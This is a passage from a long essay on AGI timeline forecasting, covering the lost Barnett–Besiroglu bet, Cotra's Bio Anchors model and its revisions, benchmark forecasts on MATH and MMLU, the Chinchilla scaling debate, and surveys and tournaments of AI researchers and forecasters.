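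Some commenters complained that the post contained no argument. One reader called it "epistemically weak" because even if it was right that AGI would not arrive by 2030, that would not show that the movement's leaders should carry on as before. Another thought that people with long timelines could appear calm and virtuous by offering bets, while those who sounded an alarm looked desperate. This reader also objected that LessWrong's moderators had put the bet on the front page but not the alarm. A moderator replied that he was excited about bets on timelines, and he persuaded the two men to adopt a more neutral title.

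Barnett answered that the post was only a bet, and that fewer people would offer bets if they had to spend hours writing out an argument for each one. That is a fair defence of the bet, but the post also rejected the alarm and warned the movement's leaders against hasty action, and those claims needed reasons. Barnett partly conceded this, saying that the post had not adequately explained why the bet was a reasonable reply.

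### How they lost

Barnett's position first weakened less than three months later, when Google's Minerva solved about half the problems in MATH. He then gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet. At the odds he had offered, those probabilities gave each bet an expected value of zero.

Barnett insisted that he had learned more about the test than about AI. He had believed descriptions of MATH as a set of hard competition problems, but when he downloaded it he found many routine exercises, some of which the calculation website Wolfram Alpha could do. The previous best score had come from a version of GPT-2, so it was a poor measure of what larger models could already do. He moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. A commenter argued that if existing models had been better at mathematics than Barnett realised, that was a reason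 to shorten his timeline, and proposed a second bet without MATH. Barnett declined, saying his mistake had been making the first bet carelessly.

By 4 November 2022, according to a note on the offer, Barnett thought he would probably lose. In December, after the release of ChatGPT, he explained his new position in *Updating my AI timelines*. He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one error can spoil everything that follows, but using them had convinced him that this was not a strong barrier. He attributed the change mainly to his own earlier ignorance, since he did not think ChatGPT's underlying model had major new capabilities.

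Barnett had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and he now thought companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years, down from his earlier estimate of twenty. He admitted that seeing almost everyone else shorten their timelines had also influenced him, even after he allowed for a bandwagon effect. He gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI and thought the single most likely year was around 2035. The median was later because he allowed for delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that his analysis was fundamentally wrong. His test for transformative AI was world output growing by more than 30% in a year, and he thought AI could become dangerous well before that.

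In a later retrospective, Barnett judged nearly all of his conditions too weak. An AI could get 25% on MMLU by guessing, and scores were on trend to pass 90% within a few years. The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months, a rate that gives a 128-fold increase over three and a half years. He had missed evidence that programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of winning an Olympiad gold medal and of driving 100,000 miles without a major mistake. The dishwashing robot was the only condition he still defended.

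Barnett was surprised that so few people had bet against him. A reader suspected that many forum members with short timelines did not fully believe what they said. Barnett thought most of them, like him, had simply not looked closely at the benchmarks.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although nobody had shown that two of the events had occurred. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject, and readers could not find a complete set of scores. Another reader suggested that a £900 million supercomputer planned by the British government would meet the spending condition. Barnett replied that the money had to be spent on training a single model. He expected to lose eventually and did not want people to spend years declaring victory early, so he paid. One of the takers said the money would go towards equipment for AI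 safety research. Besiroglu conceded separately on 23 December 2023, in a one-line note that gave no reasons.

A reader concluded that Barnett should now accept the forecast in the alarm, which put dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, saying the answer depended on what people meant by AGI. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

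On Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a small prediction market, Barnett attributed the loss to having timelines that were too long and not thinking carefully enough about the milestones. In early 2025 the market still put the chance that he and Besiroglu had been right about 2026 at 8%. Three years after the alarm, one commenter wrote that AI had met the benchmark and mathematical conditions but not the two "real world" conditions.

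## Cotra's revised forecast and others who moved their dates

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, a larger change than Barnett had made that summer. She did so mostly because she had reconsidered what an AI would have to do to transform the world and how much training that would take, and benchmark results were among her weaker reasons.

### How Bio Anchors produces a date

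Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors (short for "biological anchors"), estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra took several estimates, mostly from biology, and gave each a weight.

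| Estimate | What training would involve | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a human brain does while growing up, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
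| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The word "horizon" in the table refers to effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs, on average, before its training yields one useful piece of feedback. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, the time a person would take to go through the same experience. A language model gets feedback on every token it predicts, so its effective horizon is about one second. A model that had to finish an afternoon's project before anyone could score it would have a horizon of several hours. For a network of a given size, roughly,

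*training computation = computation per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of pieces of feedback.*

A horizon of one hour therefore makes training 3,600 times as expensive as a horizon of one second.

A developer can afford the model in the first year when

*largest training budget × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed with that year's methods.*

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so 10³¹ operations would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world produced that year. But she expected operations per dollar to double about every two and a half years, budgets to grow, and better methods to halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, up to a limit.

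The forecast gives the year when training becomes affordable, which is somewhat before anyone has built and trained the AI. It also leaves out events that might halt AI research. A reader of the 2022 update pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, this omission would matter more than almost anything in the forecast.

### The new dates

The model's median was 2052, and Cotra's personal estimate in 2020 was close to it. The table compares her 2020 and 2022 estimates.

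| Probability of transformative AI | Date given in 2020 | Date given in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | 2050 |

For 2036 itself, her probability rose from 15% to 35%. She had picked that year to test a claim Karnofsky made in 2016, that there was more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. In odds, the change is

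*(35 / 65) ÷ (15 / 85) = 0.54 ÷ 0.18, or about 3.*

Cotra's probability for 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. So her forecast changed much more for the next fifteen years than for mid-century. She called the numbers volatile and said she would not be surprised if they moved significantly again.

The new figures give transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2036. There is therefore an 85% chance that it has not arrived by 2030, and in that case the chance that it arrives in the next six years is 20/85, or about 24%.

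| Period | Probability assigned to it | Chance of arrival if it has not come before | Average chance per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 10% | About 3% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 6% | About 1% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 24% | About 4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 23% | About 6% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 20% | About 2% |

Readers objected that these rates were uneven and saw no reason for the chance to dip in the late 2020s and recover after 2030. One suggested cutting the figure for 2026 to 5%, and another suggested moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit too high and said she was tempted by the later dates, though she expected that kind of intuition to change from day to day.

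Cotra was more willing to defend the drop after 2040. She argued that developers were increasing their spending rapidly in 2022 because they had started from a low level, and that each large increase brought a new chance of success. If they had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing it. A reader accepted this but replied that nobody could know the slowdown would come around 2040, and that allowing for earlier and later slowdowns would smooth out the curve. The reply seems right, so the figures for particular years deserve less weight than the overall shift towards earlier dates.

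### Her reasons, in her order

Cotra listed seven reasons for shorter timelines, roughly from most to least important. The first was that she had changed her mind about what an AI would need to be able to do. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. If researchers needed ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI developers that made the whole field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

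This lower bar reduces the computation needed, because automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. AI development also suits training with quick feedback. Models have a great deal of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas a biology paper omits much of the thought and experiment behind it.

One reader objected that researchers' labour was not the main constraint, since the most important experiments need enormous amounts of computing. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for computers, even researchers who worked instantly would only double its speed. Another reader accepted that automated search would find many small improvements to existing methods, but saw no evidence that they would add up to an explosive feedback loop. Cotra's argument depends on the acceleration being large, and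 nobody had measured it in 2022.

Her next reason also came from rethinking, this time about how models learn new skills. In 2020 she had thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. Training for that would take a lot of compute, because each training example might be a whole new game or branch of mathematics that takes a person hours or weeks to master. This had raised her median effective horizon to several hours. By 2022 she thought the first transformative systems could do without this ability if their main job was to speed up AI research, and could later help develop more efficient learners.

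Cotra said that no new result had persuaded her that such learning took little compute. Some people cited EfficientZero, which learned how an Atari game worked from about two hours of play, but she thought a person would need only 15 to 60 seconds. A reader called the comparison unfair, because an adult has already spent years watching objects move and collide. Cotra would have counted it as evidence if a model trained on many games had learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours.

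The third reason was Cotra's modelling choice to add an estimate she called GPT-N, based on the assumption that developers could make a language model about as large as a brain and train it much as OpenAI had trained GPT-3. In her old short-horizon estimate, the effective horizon ranged from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with an average of about 32. In GPT-N it is about one second, so training would take roughly a thirtieth as much compute. She had known about this possibility in 2020, but gave it more weight once she had lowered the bar.

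The fourth was another modelling choice. Her report had extended past trends in hardware, methods and spending without accounting for what caused them. If AI products made money, companies would invest more in research, and early AI systems might do some of that research. Both effects would make progress faster than the old trends implied.

Cotra then turned to new evidence, which was that deep learning had kept improving with scale between 2020 and 2022. This moved her only modestly, because she had already given an 80% chance that larger versions of 2020 methods would be enough. Even if all of her old 15% for 2036 had depended on that premise, becoming certain of it would have raised the figure only to about 19%.

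Cotra listed fast progress on benchmarks sixth. Some scores had risen notably faster than forecasters predicted, and she thought this should shorten her timeline, but she was unsure by how much. Bio Anchors included no near-term predictions that she could compare with the results. She likened the problem to asking how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for programming over thousands of years.

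The last reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She corrected her starting figure by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which raised it almost tenfold. Falling prices alone would have taken about eight years to produce the same gain. The correction moved her forecast by much less than that because budgets were growing and methods were improving at the same time.

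### What held her back

Cotra gave two main reasons for longer timelines and judged them much weaker than the reasons for shorter ones. First, the Chinchilla result implied that a model as large as the one she had assumed would need more training data. Second, she was somewhat surprised that companies had not turned language models into more products of real value, such as assistants that wrote emails or did simple shopping. One reader attributed this to large companies' fear of embarrassment rather than to weak models. OpenAI released ChatGPT within four months of Cotra's forecast.

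She still doubted several claims that often accompany short timelines. She did not expect researchers to stumble on a "deep core of intelligence" that would suddenly make AI far more general. A reader thought the ability to automate AI research sounded like such a core. She answered that coding models already did a little of that work and would take over more of it, perhaps quickly, but without a single sudden breakthrough. She also gave only about a 15% chance that a developer would train transformative AI for less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that the developer would be a company worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology firms.

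Cotra said her post catalogued fairly gradual changes in her views over two years and that no sharp change had prompted it. She also worried about bias in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a motive to revise her dates too little. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and her career would look wiser if those friends were right. People kept telling her that her dates were too late. They almost never told her the dates were too early, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said so.

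Cotra noted that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning field since 2020. Barnett had also moved his dates earlier, and one reader said the forecasters on Metaculus had too. Many of these people read the same forum and could influence one another, so their changes are not independent confirmation of one another. Another reader was struck that Cotra, MIRI's researchers and Metaculus forecasters reached similar medians from very different arguments, all of which the reader found weak. Cotra replied that it was still worth showing outsiders that transformative AI "really could be soon".

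### Whether Bio Anchors held up

By 2026 even a median of 2040 seemed late to many forecasters, who were debating what had gone wrong in the 2020 report. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Cotra with getting the hardest parts right. AI had improved mainly because companies trained it with more computation, as she assumed, and her forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close. The essay attributes most of the error to her estimate of how quickly researchers would find more efficient ways to train AI.

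In 2023 Tom Davidson, whose research had informed Cotra's fourth reason, published a version of her model that allowed AI to speed up its own development. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the new version's inputs with figures from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow 3.6 times a year. The actual rate was 10.7 times, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

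Improvement in methods explains most of the gap. The two forecasters had expected efficiency to rise by 30% a year, but Epoch's figure was 200%, which implies that the computation needed for a given result halved about every seven and a half months. Cotra's main source was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work directly on a goal that nobody had reached and might have to solve several problems separately. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about a third of the error and her choice of source for the rest. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2020 matching AlexNet was easy.

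Cotra had warned in the report that she had spent less time on her estimate of how fast methods became more efficient than on any other main part of the model. In August 2022 a reader asked whether she still believed that efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, since newer data suggested it was doubling every year. Her update raised the starting figure for computation per dollar and allowed for faster progress if investment grew. Its list of changes did not include a correction to the past rate of efficiency improvement, so the largest error in the model seems to have remained.

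Some critics had come close to finding it. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses. He mainly meant the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, but he also noticed that little evidence supported the forecast for methods. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, expected methods to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. The model had assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

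According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's estimates barely change if one keeps only one of her biological comparisons, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, because the higher and lower figures roughly cancel out. The essay also says that the shortest horizon has been ruled out, since AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and have not become AGI. That inference confuses effective horizon length, which describes how soon a model gets feedback in training, with the length of task a finished model can do. A model that learned from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks, as Cotra had argued in 2022.

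Yudkowsky, who had attacked the biological approach before 2022, thought the framework's problems went beyond a bad input. In a later forum discussion, he said that the analysis had been obviously wrong at the time and that it reflected badly on Open Philanthropy to have sponsored and cited it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, said that his work built on Cotra's. He recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each number to one he found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050, its users did not admit to starting with an intuition and then looking for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

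Another participant defended Open Philanthropy, arguing that many effective altruists had held even longer timelines in 2020, so the report moved them in the right direction. The participant added that the report did not claim great confidence, that its footnotes mentioned advisers who expected AI sooner, and that Cotra revised her dates within two years.

Cotra's model helped locate the disagreement, because Crox could use it to trace most of a twenty-year error to one measurable rate. But it did little to settle the date while people could reasonably choose such different values for that rate. The corrected date of 2030 has not yet been confirmed either. The essay compares it with what forecasters believe now, and some of them, including Kokotajlo, formed their views partly by using the model.

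### Her forecasts since 2022

In a later forum comment, Cotra gave dates that implied a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, but they were for a considerably less demanding achievement than transformative AI and so can't be compared directly with her 2022 figures. In October 2025 she recorded an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the summary, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, she expected that in the early 2030s AI would outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task.

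Cotra made more precise predictions on 14 January 2026. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance of AI that beat the top human experts in every field, and a 0.5% chance of an irrecoverable loss of human control. She said that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen in 2026.

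Within two months she thought her forecast for software had been too cautious. She had joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and measures how long a task, in human working time, a system can complete about half the time. In January the best result was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24. In February METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 14.5 hours. In early March it found a bug and corrected the estimate to about 12, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), dated 5 March, Cotra guessed that the best result would pass 100 hours by December. She kept her 10% chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She wrote that programming was only part of the job and that AI systems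 still had worse research judgement than people. But for the first time she knew of no solid trend showing that full automation would not happen soon.

Her latest statement concerns the feedback loop that was her most important reason for revising her forecast in 2022. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, compared with ten times in Cotra's 2022 example.

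The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic" acceleration. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Because of that condition, her statement is not a forecast of superintelligence by November 2027.

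Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, went further. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given a 50% chance that a company would have a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Another member had moved his median for AI that beats the top human experts later during 2025, from 2033 to 2035. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all considered a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's estimate.

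Outsiders can't check much of that estimate. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and said that this evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. A sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that the report was "missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra agreed that the debate most urgently needed much more and much better concrete evidence.

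## Whether the 2022 model results justified shorter timelines

Cotra put benchmark scores near the bottom of her reasons for an earlier date because she could not tell how far they should move her. Bayes' rule gives part of the answer. Call the belief that AGI will arrive within some period "early", and take any result that a laboratory might publish. Then

*P(early, given the result) = P(early) × P(result, if early) / P(result).*

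P(result) is the probability the person gave the result before seeing it. Since P(result, if early) can't be greater than 1, the new estimate can't exceed the old estimate divided by P(result). So someone who gave early AGI a 20% chance and was 90% sure that a model like PaLM would appear by 2022 could raise that 20% to about 22% at most.

Someone who had given PaLM's results only a 5% chance could move much further, if they thought those results were more likely with early AGI than without it. For example, if they gave early AGI a 20% probability, and gave PaLM's results a 10% chance with early AGI and a 4% chance otherwise (about 5% overall), they should raise their probability of early AGI to 38%.

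Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. For new results alone to justify that increase, a person must have given those results at most a 43% chance beforehand. Few people record such expectations in advance, but by 2022 there were recorded forecasts for four benchmarks.

### What forecasters had expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach on each benchmark. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for 30 June in each of the next four years. The table compares their central forecasts for 2022 with the results.

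| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems from school mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice examinations in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying small images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress on the adversarial images, which test robustness, was slower than they expected. Language models have since come close to the maximum score on both MATH and MMLU.

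Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000 over four years, or about $80 for each participant, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But other forecasters did no better. Eli Lifland, who had a good overall forecasting record, later called his own MATH forecast "quite poor", and thought the result would probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the software's limits. Steinhardt had also paid a group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, without those limits. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50%, and Minerva passed 50% in 2022.

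Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even less, though hardly any had written a forecast down. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The abstract for his later talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

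However, the evidence of surprise about MATH came from a single paper. Google released Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. Had it come out a day later, the best score by the deadline would have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked too high. Because one paper can raise the record sevenfold, comparing a forecast with the record on a single day is a poor way to measure a trend.

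One commenter thought the forecasters should have been less confident, but admitted that this was hindsight. When they made their predictions, researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, and nobody had published results from prompting a model to reason step by step. Scores on a new benchmark can jump once people work on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Mathematics may be especially prone to jumps, because a model that becomes reliable at arithmetic and elementary algebra can suddenly solve many kinds of problem.

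Another reader warned against a large revision because an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Even so, the reader thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant to AGI than the average Metaculus question. In response to Minerva, Metaculus users shortened their forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from about ten years away to about seven.

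### Known methods and more computation

A reader of Cotra's August update objected that the two surprising records came from simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation. Minerva, a version of PaLM, set one of the records, and Chinchilla set the other, on MMLU.

The reader was disputing how much automated researchers could speed up AI, but the point also affects how much the scores should change forecasts. Two people may both expect AGI in 2060, one because they think larger language models will soon stop improving, and the other because they think it will take decades before anyone can afford a large enough model. Minerva is strong evidence against the first person's reason, since it shows a larger model of a familiar kind doing something that many people thought it couldn't do. The second person already assumed that more computation would make models more capable.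 They might conclude that it helps somewhat more than they thought, but Minerva didn't make computation any cheaper. Cotra's view was much closer to the second person's, which is why the scores changed it so little.

The next year's results support this reading. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, based on specific ways models were likely to improve, such as larger size, more mathematical training data and better step-by-step reasoning. Steinhardt (2023) checked them in *AI forecasting two years in*. The best MATH score had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime, and GPT-4 or a version of it had set both records, but both scores were well within the range he expected.

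Steinhardt found that he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and had not considered that the next model to set a record might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. Two forecasts are also too few to show that he was well calibrated. But the Metaculus crowd did about as well, while the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had publicly called their figure too low a year earlier, because combining Minerva's methods with Chinchilla's would already have beaten it. By mid-2022, someone who followed the research closely could predict the next year's scores fairly well, so they had less reason to shorten their timeline again when those scores arrived.

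### People who said they had seen it coming

At the end of April 2022, DeepMind published Flamingo, a model that could answer questions about pictures and videos after seeing a few worked examples. In a LessWrong discussion of it, one commenter wrote that the previous two years had gone "about how people expected", meaning people at leading AI companies whose public remarks put AGI in roughly the second half of the 2020s. The commenter said these people had "totally called all this stuff".

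The commenter added that some people with 30-year timelines, including Cotra and Christiano, had also predicted this. If people who expected AGI around 2027 and people who expected it around 2050 had both foreseen models like these, the models can't help anyone choose between the two dates, because the likelihood ratio is close to one.

The commenter gave no quotations, however. The evidence was a recollection of a remark by Jared Kaplan, who had studied how language models improve with scale, a Twitter comment by OpenAI's Sam Altman, perhaps an interview with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and a 2009 blog post by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. Another reader supplied links to three of Altman's tweets. This is weaker evidence than Steinhardt's because none of the remarks was a numerical forecast for a stated date. People also tend to remember the predictions that came true.

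It doesn't contradict his evidence. A person can correctly expect larger models to keep gaining new abilities and still be badly wrong about one exam in one year. The discussion also took place two months before Minerva, which caused the most surprise. Another commenter doubted that the news should count against the Bio Anchors dates for someone who had already allowed for it, and had mainly come to take Cotra's "lifetime" estimate, the lowest of her six, more seriously.

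People who had doubted that larger models would keep improving therefore had the most reason to shorten their timelines in spring 2022. Their revisions brought them closer to people whom GPT-2 or GPT-3 had already convinced. Anyone in the second group who shortened their timelines again after PaLM needed a further reason, such as evidence that progress was faster than even they had expected.

### Which way Chinchilla pointed

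Readers could not agree even on the direction in which Chinchilla should move a forecast. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of that size 3.5 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, the two training runs compare as follows:

*GPT-3 as trained: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.*

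*With Chinchilla's ratio: 6 × 175 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.*

The second figure is about 12 times the first. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, falling prices alone would take about nine years to make up the difference. Growing budgets and better methods would shorten that time.

The effect grows with model size. A model with 1,000 times the parameters needed about 250 times the text under the older rule but needs 1,000 times the text under the new one, which raises the compute for training by another factor of four. Anyone who thinks a transformative model needs a certain number of parameters should therefore expect it later.

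If they believe instead that the model must reach a certain level of performance, the date moves closer. Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same training computation, so a developer who wanted only to match Gopher could have done so with less. The same should be true of any other level of performance that the rule covers.

Readers discussed this disagreement in the comments on Cotra's update. One asked how the discovery could lengthen anyone's timeline, since developers could still train models the old way and having a better option can't make AGI harder to build. Another answered that it depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the forecaster assumes that the human brain is trained roughly optimally, and a model of the same size turns out to need more data for optimal training, the forecast date becomes later. If the forecaster instead fixes a target for the model's error, the date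 becomes earlier.

The first reader accepted the logic but not the assumption about size. Human brains follow quite different scaling laws from language models, and the models' laws will probably change again when developers train them on new kinds of data. The reader thought it strange to give a biological estimate so much weight that a more efficient way of scaling models counted as bad news for progress.

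This objection seems right that developers could do strictly more after Chinchilla than before. A later date follows only if a forecaster had underestimated how much training a brain-sized model needs, which would mean the older forecast was too optimistic from the start. Even then, Chinchilla implies that some of GPT-3's weaknesses came from too little text rather than too few parameters, so a smaller model might be enough. These effects partly cancel in Cotra's framework, and she counted the Chinchilla result as a modest reason for a later date. It therefore can't simply be added to PaLM and DALL-E 2 as another sign that AGI was near.

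### Machine-learning researchers

Everyone discussed so far belonged to a fairly small circle of people who read and argued with one another. That summer, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed a much wider range of researchers for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, between 12 June and 3 August.

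The survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2059. The same method had given 2061 in 2016, so the date moved two years earlier over a period in which researchers saw the whole development of large language models up to PaLM.

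That date is also probably too early as a summary of their views, because it leaves out answers to a similar question about when machines would fully automate all human jobs. In 2016, answers to that question had given much later dates.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. The mean rose from 9% to 14%, so the worried respondents were either more worried or more numerous than before. Almost half the respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and a quarter put it at zero. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, had found a median of 2%, but its question was worded differently.

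The respondents may not have thought carefully about these numbers. One group gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different group gave 10% for the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, which can't be more likely because it is only one of the ways the outcome could happen. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might come from chance differences between the groups, or from the tendency to find a more detailed story more believable.

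The next round, in 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. Their 50% date was 23 years away, or about 2047, for machines outperforming people at every task, but 92 years away for automating every job. One LessWrong reader saw this gap as proof that the typical respondent had not thought sensibly about the subject, and argued that nobody should revise their views because of the survey. That goes too far, since even poorly considered answers can show a change when researchers ask the same question twice. The 50% date for tasks moved about 12 years in a little over one year, a large change compared with two years in the previous six.

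ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys and were much harder to ignore than the spring 2022 papers. The answers about danger changed less. According to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, 38% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% a year earlier.

### A tournament about the end of the world

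The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were split about evenly between superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range predictions, and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made private forecasts, discussed them in teams, and revised them over four stages. The institute paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon, so on those questions it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

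The table shows median forecasts about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was to judge whether AGI existed. Only five AI experts answered the question about AGI, compared with about thirty for the last two rows.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
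| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' dates depended heavily on the question. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives their 50% date for "advanced AI" as 2060. But in a survey after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI to replace human labour fully or transform the world just as deeply. They gave a 3.75% chance by the same year to AI that makes the world economy grow more than 15% in one year. Yet when the institute put their forecasts of computing prices, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model, the model produced about a 35% chance by 2070 and a median of about 2090. The superforecasters evidently expected a late date for reasons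 that her model did not include.

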